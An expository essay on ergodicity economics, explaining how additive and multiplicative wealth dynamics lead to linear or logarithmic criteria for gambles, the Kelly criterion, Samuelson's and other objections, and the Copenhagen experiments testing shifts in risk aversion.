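# Additive and multiplicative dynamics: how ergodicity economics chooses a criterion for gambles

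## The rule, and the coin toss that motivates it

Ergodicity economics is a research programme in decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when outcomes are uncertain. The physicist Ole Peters began it around 2006 and developed it with Murray Gell-Mann, Alexander Adamou and others at the London Mathematical Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute. Its central rule for judging gambles depends on how wealth changes from round to round. Under this rule, a bettor compares gambles by the expected change in wealth if gains and losses add, and by the expected change in the logarithm of wealth if they compound. The expected change in the logarithm gives the growth rate that a single bettor sees over a long time.

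The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin in which heads adds 50% to the player's current wealth and tails takes away 40%. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters suggests offering the bet to a lecture audience, some of whom will accept and some refuse. The bet seems worth accepting, since the average result of a toss is a gain of 5%.

Suppose the player starts with $1 and bets everything on each of 100 tosses. The mean final wealth over all possible sequences of heads and tails is 1.05¹⁰⁰, about $131. The median is only 0.9⁵⁰, about half a cent, because a typical player throws 50 heads and 50 tails, and each head paired with a tail, in either order, multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and only about 14% of players throw that many.

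In an additive version of the game, heads adds 50 cents and tails takes 40 cents in every round, whatever the player's wealth, and the player can go into debt. The first toss is the same bet as before, but after 100 tosses mean and median wealth are both $6. A player needs at least 45 heads to finish ahead, and about 86% of players get them.

Simulations of both games agree with this arithmetic. In *Ergodicity economics a primer*, Collins simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and made 100 compounding tosses. Their mean final wealth was $16,697, their median was 52 cents, and 86% had lost money. One player held 70% of the total. That player's $117 million corresponds to 71 heads, and without it the mean would have been about $5,000. For the additive game, Collins's *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* reports a mean of $609 and 87% of players ahead, but 5,439 of the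 10,000 fell below zero at some point. The additive result therefore depends a good deal on players being allowed to borrow. If zero wealth meant ruin, a loss from which the bettor cannot recover, more than half of these players would have had to stop.

### The terms

A gamble is a set of possible changes in wealth, each with a probability. Its expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is roughly the average result when a huge number of people each play once. A time average is the average result for one bettor over many successive rounds. Dynamics are additive when each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth, and multiplicative when each round multiplies current wealth by a random factor.

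An observable is any quantity that can be measured as the game goes on, such as wealth or the change in wealth since the last round. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) call an observable ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its time average converges to that expected value with probability one. Mathematicians instead call a system ergodic if it does not split into separate parts that never mix, and the equality of averages follows from that. The literature on gambles uses only the equality.

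The rule's main rival is expected utility theory, though the two sometimes agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A utility function assigns a number to every level of wealth. For each option, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the option with the largest total. Some economists use the theory to say how people should choose, others to describe how they do. A chooser whose utility is wealth itself accepts the compounding coin. A chooser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth declines it, because with $100 in hand the expected logarithm after a toss is 4.55, against 4.61 for keeping the money. Ergodicity economics gives the same verdict on this coin as logarithmic utility, but without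 assuming anything about how much people value money.

### Deriving the two criteria

The derivation in Peters and Gell-Mann needs one theorem, the law of large numbers. If a random quantity has a finite expected value, the average of independent draws of it converges to that value with probability one as the number of draws grows.

Take additive dynamics first. Write W(0) for the starting wealth and d(1), d(2) and so on for the changes in each round. After T rounds,

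W(T) = W(0) + d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T).

Subtract the starting wealth and divide by T:

[W(T) − W(0)] / T = [d(1) + … + d(T)] / T.

The right-hand side is an average of independent draws from one gamble, so it converges to the expected change in wealth, which for the additive coin is 5 cents a round. The expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 tosses the expected gain is $5 and the standard deviation $4.50; after 1,000 they are $50 and about $14. The linear criterion is to choose the gamble with the larger expected change, because between two additive gambles that one will almost certainly leave the bettor richer if the game goes on long enough.

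Under multiplicative dynamics each round multiplies wealth by a factor r, which for the coin is 1.5 or 0.6:

W(T) = W(0) × r(1) × r(2) × … × r(T).

The law of large numbers concerns sums, and this is a product. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln r(1) + ln r(2) + … + ln r(T).

The remaining steps are the same as before. Subtract ln W(0), divide by T, and the average change in log wealth converges to the expected value of ln r. For the coin this is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, a loss of roughly 5% a round. Since the logarithm rises whenever wealth rises, the gamble with the larger expected change in log wealth almost certainly leaves the bettor richer in the end. That is the logarithmic criterion, and the quantity it compares is the time-average growth rate. (The Kelly criterion, a rule for bet sizing, stakes whatever fraction of wealth makes the expected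 logarithm largest.)

Both criteria compare rates, so if one gamble takes longer to play than another, each expected change has to be divided by the length of a round. In the 2019 article *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters gives an example without randomness. A job that pays $2,000 a month is better than an otherwise identical one that pays $12,000 a year, though $12,000 is the larger payment. For savings accounts, where interest compounds, the rate to compare is the exponential growth rate.

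Fluctuation also lowers the expected change in log wealth. For moderate changes, the expected change in log wealth is roughly the average return minus half the average squared return. The coin's average return is 0.05 and its average squared return is 0.205, which gives 0.05 − 0.1025 = −0.0525, close to the exact figure. A guaranteed return of 5% a round has the same expected value as the coin but no long-run loss. Under additive dynamics, extra fluctuation around the same mean does not change the long-run rate of gain.

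Wealth is not ergodic in either the additive or the compounding game, as Peters and Gell-Mann use the term. Collins uses it more loosely and calls the additive "system" ergodic. In the additive game, expected wealth rises by 5 cents a round, and the running average of one player's wealth never settles down. If the additive game used a fair coin, expected wealth would stay constant, but the player's average wealth would still wander further and further from it. The change in wealth per round is ergodic under additive dynamics, and the change in log wealth per round is ergodic under multiplicative dynamics. The dollar change is not ergodic in the compounding game, because its size depends on how much the player has left.

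Christiaan Huygens proposed the linear criterion in 1657. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the logarithmic one in 1814 as a measure of what money is worth to people. According to Peters and Gell-Mann, both men missed the link to the way a bet repeats. The Santa Fe Institute reports that the first textbook of the field, *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics* by Peters and Adamou, came out in June 2025.

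The logarithm can also be derived from axioms. Wheeler (2025), in *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics*, starts from a theory of rational acceptance in which the sum of two acceptable gambles is also acceptable. The paper then replaces the sum of two returns f and g with their compounded result, (1 + f)(1 + g) − 1. Given a probability for each outcome, a gamble is then acceptable exactly when its expected log return is at least zero.

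### When the linear criterion works for compounding wealth

Peters and Gell-Mann consider multiplicative dynamics more realistic in most cases. Under additive dynamics, a millionaire and a penniless person have the same chance of gaining $10,000, which is hard to believe. But the linear criterion can be a good guide for someone whose wealth compounds in two situations.

The two criteria rank gambles alike when the stakes are small relative to wealth. For a small fraction x, ln(1 + x) is very nearly x, so the expected change in log wealth is nearly the expected change in wealth divided by current wealth. The table shows a bet that wins $50 or loses $40 for people with different amounts of wealth, assuming that later stakes grow and shrink in proportion to their wealth.

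| Wealth before the toss | Expected change, as a share of wealth | Expected change in log wealth (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | +5% | −5.3 |
| $200 | +2.5% | 0 |
| $1,000 | +0.5% | +0.40 |
| $10,000 | +0.05% | +0.049 |

With wealth of $100, the criteria disagree about whether to play at all, but with $10,000 they differ by about 2%. Peters concludes that a rich person who accepts the bet may look brave beside a poor person who refuses it, though both are maximising the growth of their wealth. How closely the criteria agree depends on the bet's edge as well as the stake. A bet whose average gain is tiny compared with its swings can still be a bad one when the stake seems modest.

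In the other situation, a group pools its gains and losses. An expected value is the average over infinitely many people, so it may be relevant to a member of a large enough group. How large the group must be depends on when its members pool their results.

If they toss separately for many rounds and divide the total only at the end, each receives the group's average. That average is close to the theoretical mean only if the group is large enough to include the rare winners who account for most of that mean. Over 100 rounds, more than half of the mean comes from players with at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000. Over 200 rounds, about half comes from players with at least 143 heads, about one in two billion. The group size needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

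Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, studied the same effect in the standard continuous-time model of compounding wealth. They gave it an average growth rate of 5% per unit of time and enough noise to bring a single trajectory's growth rate down to −5%, which makes it similar to the coin toss. They proved that the average wealth of a group of any fixed size eventually grows or shrinks at the single player's rate. The average follows the expected value only for a time that rises roughly with the logarithm of the group's size. In their simulations, each doubling of the group added about 2.7 units of time. The average for Collins's 10,000 players also stopped following the expected value, and after 1,000 rounds it had fallen from $100 to $24.

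Sharing after every round requires far fewer players. Suppose three players pool their wealth and split it equally, each toss a separate coin, and then pool and split again after every round. Their shared wealth has an expected log change of about +0.016 a round, compared with −0.002 for two players and −0.053 for one. So three people who trust each other can turn a losing bet into a winning one, and adding more players brings the rate closer to its ceiling of ln 1.05, about 0.049. The exponential requirement applies to groups whose members let their wealth diverge before sharing it.

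### The general form

Wealth need not follow purely additive or purely multiplicative dynamics. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018, revised September 2026) extend the rule to a wider class of processes. They start from the aim of choosing the process that, given enough time, leaves you richer than the alternative with a probability as close to one as you like. Any strictly increasing function of wealth preserves the order of richer and poorer, so one can look for such a function, v, whose changes are independent from one period to the next and have the same distribution at every level of wealth. If such a function exists, the law of large numbers applies to its changes as it did above, and the expected change in v per unit of time is the time-average growth rate.

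Peters and Adamou call v the ergodicity transformation. It is wealth itself for additive dynamics and the logarithm of wealth for multiplicative dynamics. Maximising expected utility leads to the same choices as maximising long-run growth if the utility function is v, up to a change of scale and starting point.

Between the two familiar cases lies the square root, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested as a utility function in 1728. It fits a process whose random swings grow with the square root of wealth. If such a person's wealth quadruples, the swings double; under additive dynamics they would stay the same, and under multiplicative dynamics they would quadruple. All three cases belong to a family of utility functions common in economics,

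u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), with u(x) = ln x when η = 1.

Here x is wealth, and η (eta), the risk aversion parameter, sets the curvature of the function. A value of 0 gives a straight line, ½ the square root and 1 the logarithm, and higher values give more caution. Economists normally take η to describe a person's temperament. In Peters and Adamou's version it describes the person's circumstances, because the matching process has swings in wealth proportional to wealth raised to the power η. They also analyse an exponential function that curves the other way and matches a process whose swings shrink as wealth grows. Standard theory would attribute a taste for risk to personality, but under this process it maximises growth.

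Not every process has an ergodicity transformation. Consider wealth that moves continuously, with a steady drift a(x) and random swings of size b(x), both of which may depend on current wealth x. The function v must turn this into a process with constant drift α and constant swings β. Constant swings require the slope of v to be β/b(x), which settles v completely, apart from an additive constant. The drift of v must then come out constant as well, and it does so only if

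a(x) = b(x) × [α/β + b′(x)/2],

where b′(x) is the rate at which the swings grow with wealth. In other words, once the swings are given, the drift has a single free number left. Additive dynamics pass the test, with a and b both constant, and so do multiplicative dynamics, with both proportional to wealth.

Peters and Adamou suggest additive dynamics for a worker with a wage and no savings, and multiplicative dynamics for someone with substantial invested capital. The condition fails for an ordinary person with both, who saves a fixed amount from each pay packet and keeps everything in a fund. The random changes in the fund are proportional to wealth, so the condition requires the drift to be proportional to wealth too, but the regular savings add a constant to it. So no function of wealth works for this person at every level of wealth. If the fund grows in the long run, the logarithm still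 gives the right growth rate in the distant future, when the fund is much larger than the pay. Until then, changes in log wealth depend on current wealth, and their expected value at any one moment is not the long-run rate.

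## The Kelly criterion, and whether fastest growth is the right aim

The compounding coin is a losing game only for a player who must stake everything. Suppose the player may stake any fraction f of current wealth and hold back the rest. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, and the time-average growth rate is

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

The expression in the last bracket peaks where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4f, is zero, which gives f = 0.25. A player who stakes a quarter of current wealth on every toss grows at about 0.6% a round. At f = 0.5, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so long-run growth is zero, and at larger f it is negative.

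### Kelly's gambler

This way of choosing a stake comes from John Kelly of Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wanted a practical meaning for the rate at which a noisy channel carries information, a quantity Claude Shannon had defined eight years earlier. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of even-money bets over a private wire before betting closes. The wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p.

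Staking everything on each message maximises expected wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing it goes broke with probability one. Staking a fraction ℓ of wealth instead gives a growth rate of q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ), where q is the probability that a message is right and p the probability that it is wrong. This rate is largest when ℓ = q − p. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, the gambler stakes 20% of their wealth, which then grows by about 2% a bet. Kelly showed that the maximum growth rate, with logarithms to base two, equals Shannon's transmission rate.

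Kelly stated that he used the logarithm because it adds over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money. But if the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he cannot reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should maximise the expected value of each bet.

So Kelly's paper already contains both the linear and the logarithmic criterion, and the reason they differ. Peters wrote in 2019 that his "modest contribution" was to frame such observations as a question of ergodicity. Toda (2023) quotes this remark in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* and sees nothing new in the programme beyond Kelly. That is too harsh, since the ergodicity transformation extends Kelly's rule to dynamics he did not consider. Ergodicity economics also predicts that people's apparent taste for risk will change when the dynamics change. But for compounding wealth, the two approaches recommend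 the same stake and have the same weaknesses.

### The argument for growth

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who stake a fixed fraction. In 1961 Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to strategies that vary the stake in any way, including in response to past results. He proved that the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit with probability one, and that the expected value of this limit is at most 1. If the rival's strategy stays sufficiently different from Kelly's, the limit is zero. Breiman also proved, under a mild technical condition, that the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a distant enough target is no longer than any rival's.

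The argument that a bettor should choose the faster-growing strategy has two premises. The first is that the bets will continue for a long time. The second is that, over a long time, the faster-growing strategy ends ahead with probability approaching one.

The number of rounds a player needs to be confident of finishing ahead depends on how much the rival stakes. On the same sequence of coin tosses, a player staking a quarter of wealth has a 69% chance of being ahead of one staking half after 100 rounds, and a 96% chance after 1,000. Against a player staking an eighth, the chances are 62% and 80%. The 1993 article *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports more generally that the wait is moderate when risk is low and can be very long for risky ventures.

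When the target is not distant, Kelly's stake may not be best even by the criteria used to justify it. Breiman found a strategy that maximizes the chance of reaching a given sum in a fixed number of even-money tosses. It differs from Kelly's, but its advantage vanishes as the number of tosses grows. He also conjectured that the quickest way to reach a fixed sum is to bet Kelly's fraction up to some threshold and then try to finish in one bet. Hayes (2011) disproved this with a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

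### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971, reprinted 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson agreed that the growth maximiser is "virtually certain" to finish with more wealth in a long sequence, but denied that this makes fastest growth the right aim. A person may also care about how much more wealth the growth maximiser finishes with, and about what happens in the unlikely cases where the growth maximiser finishes behind. Samuelson opens *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) by conceding that the growth maximiser will, with odds that go to one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

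The coin shows what he meant. Take a person whose utility function has risk aversion parameter η. Staking one more dollar gains 50 cents on heads and costs 40 cents on tails, and the value of a small amount of extra money falls with wealth x as x^(−η). At the best stake the two effects balance:

0.5 × (1 + 0.5f)^(−η) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.4f)^(−η).

With η = 1 this gives the Kelly stake, a quarter of wealth. With η = 0.5 the best stake is exactly half of wealth, which makes long-run growth zero. With η = 2 it is about an eighth.

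None of these stakes depends on the number of rounds. Apart from constants, the utility of final wealth is final wealth raised to the power 1 − η, and final wealth is a product of independent factors, one for each round. Expected utility is therefore also a product with one factor for each round, so the stake that is best for one round is best for each of a thousand. When η = 1, the utilities add instead, and the result is the same. Toda derives the equivalent formula for an investor dividing money between a risky fund and a safe one. The best share in the risky fund is the growth-maximising share divided by the risk aversion parameter, however long the investor's horizon.

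The table shows what each stake does to $100 over 100 rounds.

| Stake | Long-run growth per round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth | Chance of losing more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | +0.47% | $159 | $186 | 2% |
| One quarter | +0.62% | $186 | $346 | 14% |
| One half | 0 | $100 | $1,181 | 38% |
| Everything | −5.3% | $0.52 | $13,150 | 82% |

A person with η = 0.5 prefers to stake half their wealth each round because of the rare large wins. They value 100 rounds at that stake as much as a certain $346, compared with $254 for 100 rounds at Kelly's stake. A person with η = 2 worries more about bad outcomes and values 100 rounds at a stake of one eighth at $136. For them, 100 rounds at Kelly's stake are worth exactly $100, the same as not playing. These gaps widen with more rounds, even though the Kelly bettor becomes increasingly certain to finish ahead of people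 betting the other two stakes.

Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation…*, showed that a player cannot rely on a bell curve alone to choose stakes, even though the logarithm of wealth approximately follows one after many rounds. The approximation is good in the middle of the distribution, but expected utility can depend on the extremes. For a player who stakes everything on the coin, the bell curve overestimates mean final wealth by about 40% after 100 rounds, and gives about 32 times the true value after 1,000.

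### Dollars or growth rates

The finance scholar William Ziemba, who corresponded with Samuelson and has long used Kelly's method, accepts most of this. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, Ziemba (2016) calls Samuelson's points "theoretically correct" but argues that they have little effect on the method's practical uses. He also reports the most careful defence of the method, by Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Markowitz held that if one portfolio eventually overtakes another and stays ahead for ever, it is fair to say that it does better in the long run, but that this does not tell an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon which one to hold.

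Markowitz also traced the disagreement to what people's utility depends on. Samuelson is right if people have a fixed utility function for final wealth, in which case a longer game does not strengthen the case for Kelly's rule. But if their utility depends on the growth rate they achieve, Kelly's rule is best in the limit of a long game.

Growth rates and money can look very different on the same bets. After 1,000 tosses at a quarter stake, the achieved growth rate has a mean of 0.62% a round and a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. In dollars, the median player has turned $100 into about $50,000, but a player whose growth rate is one standard deviation below the mean has about $1,500, and one whose rate is one standard deviation above has $1.7 million. As the game goes on, the uncertainty about the rate shrinks towards zero while the uncertainty about the money keeps growing.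 People spend money, not growth rates, so it is hard to see why everyone should have preferences over growth rates. Samuelson called maximising the expected average compound return an arbitrary criterion.

Peters has made the charge of arbitrariness against expected utility theory in turn. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) he objects to Cramer's square-root utility, the case η = 0.5, because a free choice of utility function "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". The objection has some merit. Expected utility theory permits η = 0.25, and a person with that value would stake about 98% of wealth on every toss of the coin, however many tosses lay ahead, and would almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

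But Peters and Adamou go too far when they write that people who follow expected utility theory are "guaranteed" to end up with less utility in the long run unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. The person with η = 2 stakes an eighth of their wealth and still gets richer in the long run, at three quarters of the maximum rate, which Kelly's fraction gives. The growth argument is therefore much stronger against staking above Kelly's fraction than below it.

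### A counterexample in three rounds

Samuelson's objection relies on utility functions, which a defender of maximizing growth may reject. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in the supplement to *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, give an example that needs only ordinary preferences about money. A person starts with $10,000 and goes through three rounds of either process A or process B. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. In each round of process B, wealth is multiplied by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10 to the power −200,000.

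The growth rates are easiest to compare in powers of ten. A changes wealth by −3 powers a round. The expected change for B is

0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) = 0.9999 − 20 = −19.0001.

A has a much higher growth rate than B, so the logarithmic criterion selects A. After three rounds under A, everyone has 10⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵ dollars, a thousandth of a cent. Under B, a person has $10 million with probability 0.9999³, or about 99.97%, and otherwise has essentially nothing, so virtually everyone would choose B.

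A defender can answer that three rounds are not a long time. After about 6,900 rounds, B's disaster is more likely than not to have happened, and after 50,000 rounds the chance of having escaped it is below 1%. By then A is almost certainly ahead, as the theorem requires, although A's wealth is only 10 to the power −149,996 dollars. This answer is correct, but it doesn't justify the rule for any particular horizon. Doctor and colleagues point out that making the disaster rarer and more severe produces a similar example for any finite number of rounds. The faster-growing gamble in any pair will prevail over a long enough horizon, but how long that is depends on the pair, and no single horizon is long enough for all of them.

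The example does depend on a peculiarity of the logarithm, which treats each further division of a negligible sum as a serious loss. A person with logarithmic utility would also choose A. The pure multiplicative model lets wealth shrink without limit, but real money has a floor. If wealth could not fall below one cent, A would reduce it by six powers of ten over the three rounds and B would increase it by about three on average, so B would have the higher expected logarithm.

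Matthew Ford and John Kay complain more broadly that the theory works only where time has already removed all measurable uncertainty. Peters and his colleagues, in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), grant that the criticism would be justified if that were so, but say that Ford and Kay have misunderstood the theory. One can calculate an expected change in log wealth for a single round, but the case for ranking gambles by that number comes from the limit of infinite time. Peters and Adamou themselves say that the randomness disappears only in that limit, so someone who will play three rounds, or thirty, needs a further reason to rank gambles this way.

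### Why practitioners stake less

Many people who use Kelly's formula stake only a fraction of what it recommends, often half, partly because they do not know the odds exactly. If the coin's chance of heads is p, the growth-maximising stake is 4.5p − 2 of wealth, so an error of one percentage point in p changes the stake by 4.5 percentage points. Suppose the player believes the coin is fair, but heads comes up only 47% of the time. The formula then leads the player to stake a quarter of wealth, which loses about 0.05% a round in the long run, whereas staking half as much, an eighth, gains about 0.13%.

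In a real case described by Ziemba, the investor Mohnish Pabrai judged that a stake in the company Stewart Enterprises had an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If a gain means exactly doubling, Kelly's formula recommends investing 97.5% of one's wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba's reasons for caution include mistaken probabilities, other opportunities for the money and the difficulty of getting in and out of a large position.

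The other main reason is the size of the losses along the way. Ziemba and a colleague simulated 700 successive bets for 1,000 bettors who each began with $1,000. The bets returned an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. The median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269 and the median half-Kelly bettor with $8,043. But 130 of the Kelly bettors did not finish ahead, compared with 46 of the half-Kelly bettors, and the unluckiest Kelly bettor finished with $18. Even bettors who finish well may spend long periods far below an earlier peak. *A Rational Risk Policy?* (2023) cites evidence that investors underestimate how long and deep such falls normally are, which makes them more likely to abandon a sound strategy at a bad moment.

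Halving the stake costs less growth than one might expect, because the growth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Ziemba's figures for a blackjack player with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet show the exchange:

| Stake | Chance of doubling before halving | Growth, relative to Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Half Kelly (1% of wealth) | 89% | 75% |
| Kelly (2%) | 67% | 100% |
| Twice Kelly (4%) | 50% | 0 |

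Staking more than the Kelly fraction reduces both growth and safety, and Ziemba treats the Kelly stake as the most anyone should consider betting. Below that stake, more safety means less growth, and the growth criterion alone doesn't determine how much growth to give up for safety. Ziemba notes that most users pick their fraction ad hoc. Half Kelly is close to what someone with η = 2 would choose, so a bettor who settles on it is acting on a risk preference, much as Samuelson said he did.

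## Does expected utility theory ignore time? The dispute and the experiments

Peters uses the growth criterion to criticize economics as well as to advise gamblers. In his 2019 article, he argues that economics made a foundational mistake about time and has been explaining away the consequences ever since.

A person lives through only one of the outcomes averaged in an expected value and cannot collect the winnings of copies of themselves in parallel universes. Peters considers this average meaningful only when many real people share their results or when it equals the time average for one person. He argues that theorists who judged gambles by expected value tacitly assumed the two averages were equal. When people turned down bets with a positive expected value, economists attributed this to psychology and described it with a utility function. Peters and Adamou see that function as extra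 freedom to make an irrelevant average fit people's behaviour. Doctor and colleagues quote Peters as writing, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are."

Economists reply that expected utility is a score for ranking options, not an amount that anyone has to receive. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started with conditions on a person's choices. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. No prize is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if the person prefers gamble A to gamble B, they still prefer A after both gambles are mixed with the same chance of a third prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The average over outcomes therefore follows from consistent choice,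 and it applies to a single person choosing once. None of the conditions involves ergodicity, whereas Peters's own theory needs an ergodic quantity, as Doctor and colleagues point out.

Expected utility theory also doesn't have to treat each round separately. An economist can work out the distribution of wealth after all the rounds and apply the utility function to that, as Samuelson did. So the charge that the theory ignores time is wrong about its logic, though it has more force against the way people often teach and apply it. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), by a statistician, sides with the economists but blames them for training generations of students in an oversimplified version of the theory.

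Peters also has a point about the axioms, which allow a utility function of almost any shape. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, is unconvinced by most of Peters's argument but is interested in his idea that the dynamics might determine how curved the function is.

### What the equivalence shows

Peters and Hulme (2025), in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, restate the case with an investor who can borrow without interest and puts a multiple L of their wealth into a risky fund. The fund has average growth μ and volatility σ. The investor's long-run growth rate is Lμ − L²σ²/2, which is largest at L = μ/σ². An investor who maximises expected utility chooses L = μ/(ησ²), where η is the risk aversion parameter, a rule that Toda also derives. The two multiples are equal only when η = 1, where the utility function is the ergodicity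 transformation. Peters and Hulme conclude that expected utility theory either yields less utility in the long run or turns into ergodicity economics and adds nothing.

The argument depends on what maximising utility means. Peters and Hulme use μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2 in their simulation, which are plausible yearly figures for a stock fund. With these values, the growth maximiser invests 1.25 times their wealth, and an investor with η = 2 invests 0.625 times theirs. The growth maximiser has a 63% chance of being ahead of the other investor after 30 years, and that chance takes nearly 700 years to reach 95%.

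Even then the growth maximiser's advantage in utility is slight. If x is wealth as a multiple of its starting value, utility with η = 2 is 1 − 1/x, which never exceeds 1. Wealth grows without limit under both strategies, so utility approaches 1 under both and the gap closes. The growth maximiser almost certainly ends up with more utility, as Peters and Hulme say, but the cautious strategy still has higher expected utility at every date because of the unlikely cases, which Samuelson stressed, where the growth maximiser finishes far behind.

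The equivalence is mathematical and holds in both directions. It can be interpreted to mean that people have logarithmic utility because their wealth compounds, or that growth maximisers simply have logarithmic tastes, and the algebra supports both equally. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) works out which axioms a person's preferences must satisfy for that person to maximise time-average growth, which puts the growth criterion in the form economists use.

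The interpretations do lead to different predictions when the same person moves from one kind of dynamics to another. If η is a fixed trait that people apply to each choice separately, it should stay the same. If people maximise growth, η should go from 0 under additive dynamics to 1 under multiplicative dynamics.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with Toda's charge that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it has produced few testable implications and so cannot be falsified. A theory that predicts two specific values of η in advance is easier to falsify than one that allows each person any value. Toda himself accepts that one could test the growth-maximising portfolio against investors' behaviour. Some of his other evidence, such as how few of Peters's papers appeared in economics journals, concerns who reviewed the work, not whether it is right.

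Toda's stronger argument concerns spending. He describes an investor who lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income in each, and has to decide how much to spend as well as how to invest. Standard economic theory can solve this problem given the investor's utility function, income and returns. Maximising the growth of wealth fails here because all spending slows growth, so the best plan would be to spend nothing. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about people who want to avoid temporary falls in income, or to spend more while raising children.

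### The first Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested the prediction on 18 people in a brain scanner in Copenhagen. On each of two days, a participant received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched abstract images change that sum. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied the participant's wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Nobody told the participants that the days would differ. After learning the images' effects, they chose between two gambles 312 times a day, without seeing the results. Each gamble was a fair coin toss between two images. At the end of each day, the computer picked ten of their chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to their money.

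The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The estimates rose by 1.00 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and they rose for every participant.

The evidence is weaker for the choices that separate the two criteria most directly. For example, a participant with 1,000 kroner might choose between a gamble that wins 428 or loses 321 and one that wins or loses 107. The first has the higher expected change in wealth, and the second has the higher expected change in log wealth. The criteria disagreed in this way in only 25 of the 312 trials each day. On the multiplicative day, participants took the logarithmic option in 72% of these trials, as the theory predicts. On the additive day they took it in 49%, though the theory predicts that they would favour the linear option. An even split could come from guessing or from a level of risk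 aversion between those the two criteria imply. Choices clearly shifted between the days, but the case for linear choice under additive dynamics depends on the fitted model.

Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the study, objected that Meder and colleagues had applied expected utility to each choice as if participants received its outcome immediately. They received only the final sum, so the utility function should apply to that. Participants also could not work out how 312 choices would combine into a payment. Compounding effects are harder to judge than additive ones, and people tend to avoid gambles whose odds are unclear, so the extra caution could be a response to ambiguity. And because payments had to stay between zero and a maximum, neither game was purely additive or purely multiplicative. In the learning phase, Meder and colleagues also discarded any sequence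 of images that would have taken wealth below zero or above 5,000 kroner, which removed mainly unlucky sequences in one condition and mainly lucky ones in the other.

The objection about final sums has substance, because a single, fixed utility function can produce a shift in the predicted direction. A person with logarithmic utility for their final payment would behave as if η = 1 in every round of a multiplicative game, because each choice multiplies that payment. If the same person had 1,000 points in an additive game and was fairly sure of finishing with about 5,000, they would treat a loss of 100 as 2% of their wealth instead of 10%. An analyst who looked at each choice on its own would then record an η of about 0.2.

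This explanation doesn't easily account for the size of the shift that Meder and colleagues found. Only ten outcomes counted, so even a participant who always picked the gamble with the higher average would have finished the additive day with about 1,550 kroner. The same reasoning then gives an η of about 0.65, far above the estimate of 0.15.

### A larger test

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, redesigned the experiment to meet these criticisms. The colleagues include Peters and Oliver Hulme, who also worked on the first study. They registered the design and the main analyses before collecting data. They planned to test between 50 and 150 people and to stop once the Bayes factor passed 10, meaning the data were at least ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. They stopped at 58, after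 excluding eight people who had not learned the images well enough and two who should not have taken part.

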